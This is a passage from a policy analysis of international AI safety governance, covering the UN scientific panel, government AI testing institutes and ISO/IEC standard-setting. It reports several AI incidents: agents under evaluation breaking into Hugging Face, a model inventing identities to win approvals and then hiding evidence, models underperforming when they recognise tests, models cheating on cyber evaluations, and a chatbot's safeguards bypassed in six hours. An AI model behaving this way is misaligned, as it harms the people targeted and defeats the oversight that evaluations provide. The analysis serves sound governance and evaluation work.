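The UN supports the panel from its existing budget, and the resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to make donations, which must be public. The panel's secretariat has thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund, and acknowledged that the panel could not have done its work without its donors. No AI developer is on that list, but the resolution would allow one to donate.

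The panel's greatest strength is its control over publication. Its members decide what goes into its reports, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. UN officials coordinate the secretariat, but the staff who help draft the reports answer to the panel on matters of substance. While governments were negotiating the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting an advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The resolution did not include such a council. Governments have much more control over the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI panel can publish faster and more bluntly, but governments may find its conclusions easier to ignore because they never agreed to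 them.

### The objections

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution founding the panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 UN member countries did not vote.

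The United States called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Its delegate said that the country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent. The objection about authority seems exaggerated, because the panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The complaint about selection is more reasonable. The UN published its criteria, but officials chose among the 2,600 applicants and governments voted on the finished list.

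Ukraine supported the panel but worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. China did not object to the panel but urged its members to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a "core issue". Many governments share that priority, which competes with risk assessment for the time of the panel's 40 part-time experts.

### A preliminary report and a brief

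The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report's subjects range from jobs and education to child safety and languages. Members broadly agreed on the text, though none had to endorse every point.

The findings on evaluation matter most for standards. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Developers also set their own risk thresholds, without standardised tests or outside verification. The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is routine, and concluded that assurance of AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. It called the institutions needed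 to assess capability and risk independently "embryonic".

Better access would not be enough, because most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the staff to assess a frontier model. Assessment is also harder because some models can recognise a test, and the panel warned that they might then perform below their real ability. One response is to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. With a closed model, outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them much deeper access than an ordinary customer has.

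The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may also issue short briefs on urgent subjects. The first, published on 21 September 2026, covers the July incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

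The immediate lesson was about basic security failures, but the panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it rightly refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable.

The members produced this brief just over two months after the incident, which is very fast for an international body. The next annual report should be ready for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

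### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is older and narrower. Governments at the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, asked for a scientific review of the risks from advanced AI. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, says on its page *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* that the British government published an interim version in 2024 and that the first full report followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France. The second full report came out in February 2026.

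Bengio chairs the *Safety Report* too. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and Britain provides the secretariat. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. The writers did not have to accept comments from the panel or from companies. The UN panel has a clearer claim to speak to the whole world, because the General Assembly appointed its members, but the *Safety Report* is more useful to somebody writing a safety standard, because it covers only the risks of general-purpose AI, and in more detail.

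Having the same person in charge of both has practical advantages. The UN panel drew on the *Safety Report* repeatedly, and could hardly have produced a report from nothing four months after its first meeting. But it also makes agreement between the two weaker evidence than it looks. For example, the UN panel cited the *Safety Report* when it concluded that safety assurance rests on developers' goodwill, so the two reports are not independent assessments of that claim.

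There is no sign that Bengio has pushed either group towards a conclusion its members did not share. The overlap would become a problem if a government challenged a finding in the *Safety Report* and asked the UN panel to review it. Bengio would then be judging his own work, as two JECFA scientists did in the WTO's hormone dispute.

### What neither group can do

The UN resolution limits the panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and the *Safety Report* also draws on existing studies. Neither the panel nor the *Safety Report* team has a mandate to test a model or set a threshold for danger, and neither can require a developer to hand over unpublished results. In its work on the Hugging Face incident, the UN panel had no right to question OpenAI's staff or obtain the company's records. The resolution lets members consult outside experts informally, so they can ask a developer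 for help, but the developer can refuse.

Biology illustrates the gap between a synthesis and a standard. The panel found that AI is gradually reducing the expertise someone needs to make a dangerous biological agent. But it listed this among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, because scientists do not understand the extent of the risk well. A committee writing a standard would need to know how much help from a model is too much, just as the equivalent committee for food gets a figure in milligrams from JECFA.

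The panel's mandate also excludes military uses of AI, so the panel left out the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. A standard for models that could help an army build weapons would need a different assessor.

JECFA doesn't run tests or have legal power over companies either, but companies send it their data because they need its approval. So the UN panel might not need its own computers and engineers to become a real assessor, but it would need rules for handling confidential files, and some permission that developers value would have to depend on its verdict. At present, a developer gains almost nothing by sending the panel an unflattering test result.

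### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) remains the most detailed proposal for an international body with real power. Its International AI Organization would certify countries rather than license companies or approve individual models.

Each member government would regulate the developers based in its country, and the organisation would check whether that government's rules and enforcement met an agreed international standard. A country that fell short would lose its certificate. Other members would then refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from that country, and they could also stop selling it specialised chips. Developers there would have a strong reason to press their government to comply. Parts of this design come from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping and from the Financial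 Action Task Force, which works against money laundering.

This arrangement largely solves the access problem. Developers would show their secrets to a national regulator that can already compel them to do so, and foreign inspectors would mainly need to see how the regulator works. Governments would find this easier to accept than having an international team examine their companies' models.

The drawback is that the international body learns about the models second-hand. If a national regulator were too friendly with its country's largest developer, an inspector could find every procedure in order and still miss a dangerous model. The proposal also needs countries to agree on a minimum standard, and somebody has to do the risk assessment behind it.

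The sanction would work best against countries that develop few advanced AI models. The UN panel counted 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world, so the United States and China produced 88 percent of the total. A small country could not risk losing its certificate, but few governments would ban every American product that contains AI. Any that tried would probably face a complaint at the WTO, where a certification scheme run by a closed club might not count as an international standard. The threat would be believable only if the United States or China joined and agreed to enforce it.

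### The statement by 21 countries

Political leaders have since asked for something similar, with much less detail. In June 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told G7 leaders that the world needed an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial expert analysis, SecurityWeek reported. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission jointly called for tighter control of frontier models. Signatories included the leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore.

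*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the call's proposals. Testing before release would become mandatory, and qualified outside experts would have enough access to each model to assess its risks. Governments would coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They would also make sure that countries in every region could get scientific advice and evaluations they trust. UN members would consider creating a new body to set standards, verify compliance and call governments together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

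The statement has no legal force. The signatories would have to pass their own laws to make testing mandatory, and those laws could apply to foreign developers that want to sell in their markets. The leaders did not specify who would choose and pay the outside experts, although that would largely determine how independent the experts were.

The new body would also combine jobs that the Codex system keeps apart. A decision that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger an emergency meeting of governments. If the officials who made that decision also wrote the standard and checked compliance, they would be under heavy pressure to find that a model fell just below the threshold. A separate scientific committee that published its findings before governments met would be better protected from that pressure.

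The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. A rule that applied only among the signatories would not cover most frontier developers, unless their governments joined later or the signatories made market access depend on compliance.

### The Paris Call

France endorsed a different text seven weeks later. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, in person and by video, and announced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which presents building safe AI as a shared responsibility. Leaders from Britain, Japan, Canada and five other countries took part, as did Bengio, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and executives from seven companies.

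Fewer governments signed the Paris Call than attended the meeting. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States are not on the list, though others may still join. The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

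The fullest account of the commitments is in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, drawing on existing arrangements and the international network of government AI institutes. The evaluations will concentrate on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and on loss of control. Developers promised to:

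- make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models;
- tell the public about known capabilities, limitations and risks;
- set up ways to shut their systems down;
- strengthen their internal oversight.

Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including harm across borders. The signatories will also study whether they need a special mechanism for international cooperation on serious incidents.

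The Paris Call therefore has outside experts do the assessment, with government institutes helping to shape the methods. It is the only one of these three plans that developers have signed, which gives it an advantage on access. But "making evaluation easier" could mean anything from a few days with the finished product to months with the model's internal workings. The French communiqué has no timetable and no penalties (Libnanews, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth, which is fair, since a developer that broke its promise would risk only embarrassment.

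Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. This would help everyone who now relies on scattered company reports, including the UN panel. How much it helps depends largely on who decides which results are sensitive. A developer may have a good reason to withhold a test result that shows exactly how its model helps with a pathogen, but it could give the same reason for withholding any embarrassing result. The repository could at least record that each test took place, who ran it and whether the model passed. EFSA already keeps a similar record of companies' food safety studies.

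### Legitimacy, speed and the two largest AI powers

The UN panel's history partly supports the view that international bodies are slow. After the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, it took 21 months for governments to set up the panel and for its members to write their preliminary report. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would have doubled three to five times in those 21 months.

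Diplomacy took up most of that time. Once the members had met, they finished a broad report in four months and later wrote a brief on a current incident in about two. So a standing body can work reasonably quickly once its members are in place. The delay comes from creating it or changing its powers, and a body with legal force would take longer to negotiate than one that only publishes reports. It would make sense to agree on how to appoint members and handle confidential data well before agreeing on any threshold.

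Broad membership makes it harder to get access to models. The UN panel has members from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, which is part of its claim to speak for the world. For the same reason, American officials would probably not let it examine an unreleased American model that is good at cyberattacks, and Chinese officials would be just as wary about their own. The panel itself expects national security to restrict access to the most powerful models. A smaller group of allied governments could get much more access, but other countries would have less reason to trust its findings.

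One possible answer is to divide the work. National institutes or cleared experts would test the models, and an international panel would decide in advance what they must test and report, then review the results. JECFA relies on company studies in a similar way, but here the testers would not work for the company. The panel would still have to trust results it could not reproduce. It could reduce that problem by asking institutes in two countries to test the same model separately, if both governments agreed.

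The United States seems more willing to talk than to accept an outside assessor. It opposed the UN panel and did not sign the September statement, but it sent its Treasury Secretary to the Paris talks. American developers went further than their government by signing the Paris Call. Such promises can work for a while without the government's support, but unlike a law, they do not bind a developer that changes its mind.

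China has been more comfortable with the UN, where it can combine AI governance with help for developing countries. The French presidency listed no Chinese leader among the participants in Paris. In September 2026, however, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the American side announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Exchanging honest incident reports through that channel could do more for safety than a treaty that neither country had signed. But talks between officials do not produce a scientific assessment, and other countries could not check what the two governments told each other.

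Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that countries could oversee models in different ways, which suggests that even sympathetic governments may resist a single international rule. Britain wants to advance international standards during its G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute. A UN meeting is scheduled for 15 December 2026.

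The UN's review of the Global Digital Compact, due in 2027, may be the most practical opportunity to expand the panel's role. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference then, and it could let the panel receive confidential test results and publish conclusions about them, a modest change that needs no new treaty. Developers would still have little reason to send their results until at least one large market made a model's release depend on the panel's opinion.

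## Government AI institutes: the United Kingdom, the United States and their network

Some developers let government scientists test their models, often before release, although no law in Britain or the United States requires this. The best-known testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike the UN panel, they can run their own experiments on a frontier model.

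Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. It is a directorate of the government's science and technology department, so it answers to ministers. It has about 100 staff, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million (about $480 million) of public money, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The American centre was due to receive about $10 million this year. The British figure seems to cover several years, so the difference in annual funding is smaller than the two figures imply, but still large.

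CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its present name reflects an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

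### From access to a published result

Under voluntary agreements, the main developers give the AI Security Institute their models before release. In its first year, the institute concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. Its staff test what a model can do with its safeguards switched off, and how hard those safeguards are to get past. They recently needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and make it give hacking tips.

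AISI's hardest test of capability so far is Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network built for practice attacks) that imitates a company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The model starts on a computer connected to the network but has no login for the company's systems. It has to gain administrative control of the research division, and the designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

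AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Some news reports led with a much quicker run. For example, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported one that took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A standard would have to specify whether the best run or the typical one counts.

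AISI attached many caveats, including that the network had no human defenders and that some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than the designers had intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI still said the findings should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve on them. That is a fair description of the models' skill, but a less fair prediction of how often they would have broken into the network as designed, because the router fault helped them.

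The result also concerns the hazard much more than the risk, because AISI did not estimate how likely a real attack is or how much damage it would do. The NCSC told organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet and to rehearse their response to an attack. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

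AISI shares its findings with developers, who can fix weaknesses before release. It also shares them with national security agencies and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The public gets less detail, and in February 2024 the trade association techUK (2024) reported that AISI would keep detailed results and methods private so that nobody could game the tests. At one point AISI had evaluated 22 models under anonymous labels but published detailed results for only two, according to Raconteur. AISI has since become more open, at least about cyberattacks, and it published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model.

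Testing can itself cause harm. In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a Mythos model that invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions and then tried to hide the evidence. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. AISI later published an analysis of why the model behaved this way and described its new security measures. It deserves some credit for reporting its own failure, but any body that tests dangerous models needs containment at least as good as a developer's.

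### Three successes in ten attempts

Before Zero Energy, AISI used an easier range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. If a standard required extra safeguards for any model with a success rate of 50 percent or more, it would cover only the later version.

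Ten attempts are too few to support that distinction. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. The table shows the intervals for AISI's two results and for the same success rates if the institute had made 100 attempts.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
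| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |

With ten attempts, the two intervals overlap from 26 to 65 percent, and both include the limit. The early version would have reached the limit with two more successes, and the later version would have fallen below it with two fewer. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50 percent would succeed six or more times out of ten in 38 percent of such tests, and three or fewer times in 17 percent.

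With 100 attempts, the intervals no longer overlap, although a 60 percent result would still only just clear the limit. The extra runs need not be very expensive, since 100 runs would cost about $17,000 at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. They would take 64 days one after another, but an institute with enough computers could run many at once. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that continues testing where the uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise enough.

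A standard could also state how to treat uncertainty. For instance, it might require safeguards unless the whole interval lies below 50 percent. Under that rule, both versions of Mythos Preview would need safeguards. The rule would be cautious, and it would give developers a reason to welcome more testing. But choosing between a cautious rule and a lenient one means deciding how much risk to accept, so governments should choose beforehand, as Codex members are supposed to do with their risk assessment policy.

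The intervals also leave out some important sources of error that more runs would not correct, such as a computing limit that is too low or a scoring rule that rewards cheating. AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use changes the agent's measured ability, and even how fast the frontier appears to advance. It has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

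### The argument for institutes as standard-setters

In 2024 Fort argued that government institutes should help write international standards for frontier AI. They have technical staff and the credibility of a public body, already cooperate across borders, and can bring together companies, academics and other interested groups at home. Existing standards bodies mostly lack deep expertise in frontier AI, so their delegates may rely heavily on industry.

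Fort judged three possible groups of countries by three criteria. Responsiveness is how quickly a group can write and revise standards. Legitimacy depends on whether a broad range of countries and other interested parties take part and accept the result. Expertise is the technical knowledge needed to write a standard that people can apply and check.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards |
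|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in 2024 | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, testing and management |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Management, such as plans for responding to incidents |
| Members of the ISO and IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Terminology and interfaces |

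Fort wanted the groups to work in parallel. For example, the Seoul signatories could agree on a threshold quickly and later submit it to ISO and the IEC. The ratings are Fort's judgements, not measurements, but they reflect a real trade-off, in that the standards that most need a risk assessment went to the group with the least legitimacy.

Five countries had institutes in August 2024, and governments including Australia, France, India and China have since set up similar bodies. China's is especially relevant because Fort's second group needed a Chinese counterpart, and none formally existed when Fort wrote. The channel for AI incidents that the United States announced in September 2026 is also close to the subject Fort thought the two countries could most usefully standardise.

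The first group now looks weaker. Fort expected its members to agree fairly easily because they had similar values and attitudes to risk. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a single set of global principles and standards, and President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

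Even if the institutes agreed on which tests to use, they would struggle to keep them up to date. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and expected to use it for much longer, but a model solved it the first time the institute tried. A standard that named that range as its test would have been out of date almost at once. A safer standard would set out how assessors choose, report and replace tests, and let the institutes change the tests.

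### Access and the White House

AISI has no legal power to make developers provide a model for testing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective but points out that it relies on developers' goodwill. This arrangement worked well for almost three years. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing.

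ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, and that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

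On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior American official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. AISI's early work on Astra is consistent with that statement only if the American review came first or the policy had exceptions.

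*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarised reports on 11 October that the White House had since reversed its decision. The same month, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so his statement alone did not show that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing. The December results showed that OpenAI had done so, as the company said AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

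The interruption was therefore short and may have done little practical harm. But it showed that a developer's goodwill is not enough if its own government objects. The Indian Express reported that Narayan acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A standard requiring AISI's verdict before a model's release could not have been applied to Mythos 5.1.

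### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the order told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release.

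Participation is voluntary, because an executive order cannot impose new duties on companies unless a law authorises it. Developers still have strong reasons to cooperate. The government had used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group for its first two weeks. About 100 organisations received early access under this process, but nobody published the criteria for choosing them.

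The White House says it will keep the framework secret. De Mooy accepts that governments should review powerful models and that some technical details should be classified, but thinks developers should be able to predict whether a model will need a review. Under export controls on encryption, the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, it could similarly publish the types of capability that trigger a review.

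De Mooy also wants a fixed time limit for reviews, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. The developer would receive written reasons and could appeal to another authority. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a developer that knows the exact test can train a model to pass it. This justifies hiding the test questions, but not the list of dangers or the number of models reviewed. Secrecy also makes the review almost useless for an international standard, because other countries cannot adopt a threshold they have not seen and cannot tell whether the reviewers treated American and foreign models alike.

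The 30-day limit is harder to judge. It is probably long enough to repeat existing tests many times, but AISI needed five months to build a new one. If reviewers found an unfamiliar danger late in the month, automatic release would favour the developer. De Mooy's exception for a specific legal power would help only if Congress had given officials a suitable power.

The order also appears to have reduced what the public learns from CAISI. Days after Trump signed it, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing model assessments. In July, AISI's website still carried a joint assessment by the two institutes of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which they found trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. That finding may well be right, but it would be worrying if the centre could publish assessments only of foreign models.

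### The network and its joint tests

The institutes also work together through a network that governments proposed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and describes narrower technical work, which may make it easier for governments with different views on regulation to stay involved.

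Much of the cooperation happens between pairs of countries. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. Later that year, they evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released. Britain's 2026 agreement with Australia provides for staff exchanges and joint research on measurement, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*.

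The network has also run joint testing exercises. In July 2025, AISI described one that aimed to improve methods for testing AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Members have since met to identify where they agree on good practice and which questions remain open, most recently in Seoul in July 2026.

Shared methods are a necessary start, but they don't show how often two institutes would reach the same verdict on the same model. There are reasons to expect disagreement. Raconteur reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both complained about the lack of standardisation between the British institute and its American counterpart. AISI's own finding about computing budgets shows that an institute that gives an agent more computing power may find a danger that another misses.

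Two institutes could also disagree by chance alone. If a model's true success rate is 50 percent and each institute flags it when it succeeds in at least five of ten attempts, they would reach opposite verdicts 47 percent of the time, even if both ran the same test correctly. Governments would probably suspect bias, especially if the model came from a rival country.

The network could measure how much results vary between institutes by having several of them test the same model without seeing each other's results, and then publishing the spread. Differences too large to be chance would point to a problem with the methods. If the results were similar, a country without its own institute would have a better reason to rely on another country's.

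AISI has made such comparisons easier by releasing much of its testing software. Its Engineering Playbook invites other organisations to use the same design for "building their own AISI". However, institutes that use the same software can share its flaws, so at least some should build their tests independently.

### Best practice without requirements

Fort thought the AI Security Institute (AISI) would need a wider mandate before it could help set standards. It now has something close to one, because in September 2026 Burnham committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, explains how the institute will contribute.

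It plans to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". The post also argues that risks now emerge while developers are still building a model. A test just before release would come too late. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, occurred during an evaluation inside OpenAI.

On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine the operator's rules or safeguards. The definition excludes cases where an outside attacker tricks the agent, because the document treats those actions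 as instructed.

This definition could help an international body count incidents the same way everywhere. The practices also recommend independent external auditors and a risk assessment before each training run. But the developer's own leaders decide whether the risk is acceptable and training can begin.

Both institutes are therefore helping to write the early drafts of standards, somewhat as experts from regulators and companies do in the ICH. Unlike the drug regulators, AISI has no final say over the text and cannot refuse a product. Its approach may produce better technical advice, because developers have good reasons to share their knowledge with a body that makes no demands. But if developers reject its advice on an expensive safeguard, AISI can only try to persuade them.

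### Independent of companies, less so of governments

AISI is fairly independent of industry in how its staff are appointed and paid, because it is part of a government department and publicly funded. It designs its own tests and publishes results that developers might prefer to keep private. It says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which is some evidence that it is willing to criticise developers.

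The UK institute has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it has worked with Anthropic on a study of how attackers can corrupt training data. Some of its staff came from the industry, where salaries are higher and they may hope to work again. There is no sign that these ties have softened its findings. The larger weakness is that it depends on developers for access, and a developer that dislikes one assessment can refuse to take part in the next.

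AISI does worse on independence from governments. A minister's department employs the people who write its reports. Prime Minister Burnham received the Zero Energy findings before he gave a speech on 30 November about keeping AI under human control, and the public saw them the next day. On the day of the speech, his office also published a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated 29 November. Governments normally hear about security threats first, but Burnham also wants an international agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency, so his government benefits politically from the institute's prominence.

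CAISI is more exposed to political pressure. It is part of the US government, which has reportedly restricted its publications and has given the NSA the leading role in reviewing new models. The government also wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones. If one of its assessments found an American model safe, foreign governments would have good reason to doubt it, even if CAISI's scientists had done excellent work.

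Britain has no major frontier developer, so its institute has less reason to favour a national company but also less leverage over the companies it tests. The governments with the most secure access to models tend to have the strongest commercial interest in the test results.

Parliament could reduce some of these problems by requiring developers to give AISI access to a frontier model before selling it in Britain. It could also require the institute to publish its main findings within a fixed period, so that ministers could not quietly hold them back. But the law could not override an American order to withhold a model, and a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably give up the British market. Britain would also need a lasting agreement with Washington to protect its access.

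## ISO, IEC and the European committees that write AI standards

The AI Security Institute hopes its advice will feed into formal technical standards. The main international committee writing those standards for AI is SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the IEC whose members are national standards bodies such as Britain's BSI. By July 2026, it had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

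### From a proposal to a published standard

A national body usually starts the process by proposing a project. The other members vote on it, and several of them must promise to send experts. A working group then writes a draft, and national bodies collect comments at home and send them back. Under the ISO/IEC directives, the text moves from a working draft to a committee draft, then a draft International Standard and a final draft. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi give the usual development time as 18, 24 or 36 months.

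Each country has one vote. Under ISO's long-standing rules, a draft International Standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. SC 42 has 45 participating members. If all of them voted and nobody else did, 12 votes against would block a standard. The Codex limits for ractopamine, which were narrowly adopted, would have failed by a wide margin under these rules.

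This high bar means a published standard has broad support. It also makes a specific danger threshold hard to adopt, because a fairly small group of countries can block it. Members can more easily agree on a procedure that leaves each company to set its own threshold.

Members review each published standard at least every five years and decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it. Some details of the process may be changing, since ISO (2026) announced that a single rulebook for both organisations would take effect on 5 October 2026.

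### The drafters judge the evidence

SC 42 has no equivalent of JECFA. When a working group has to decide whether a test predicts real harm, the experts writing the standard decide themselves. National bodies can object when they vote, but the committees that advise them are made up of similar people, often from the same companies.

Employers probably send and pay most of these experts, though recent figures are lacking. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had to rely on a 2004 study of ISO standards. In that study, industry and consultants together made up half the participants, academics less than a tenth and NGOs 3 percent. The group also reported that company employees had edited six of the seven ISO/IEC standards for which it found a named editor, and that a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired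 SC 42.

The drafters' background may influence how they define risk. In ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations should manage AI, "risk" means risk to the organisation. The EU's AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. If a company could harm its customers without being caught or sued, the risk to the company would be small but the risk to people would be large. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit.

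A management standard is meant to help an organisation reach its own goals, so the definition does not prove bad faith. But the same expert said that nobody on SC 42 challenged it until Europeans tried to use it for regulation. The European Commission then ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management provisions.

### Singapore's proposal for testing generative AI

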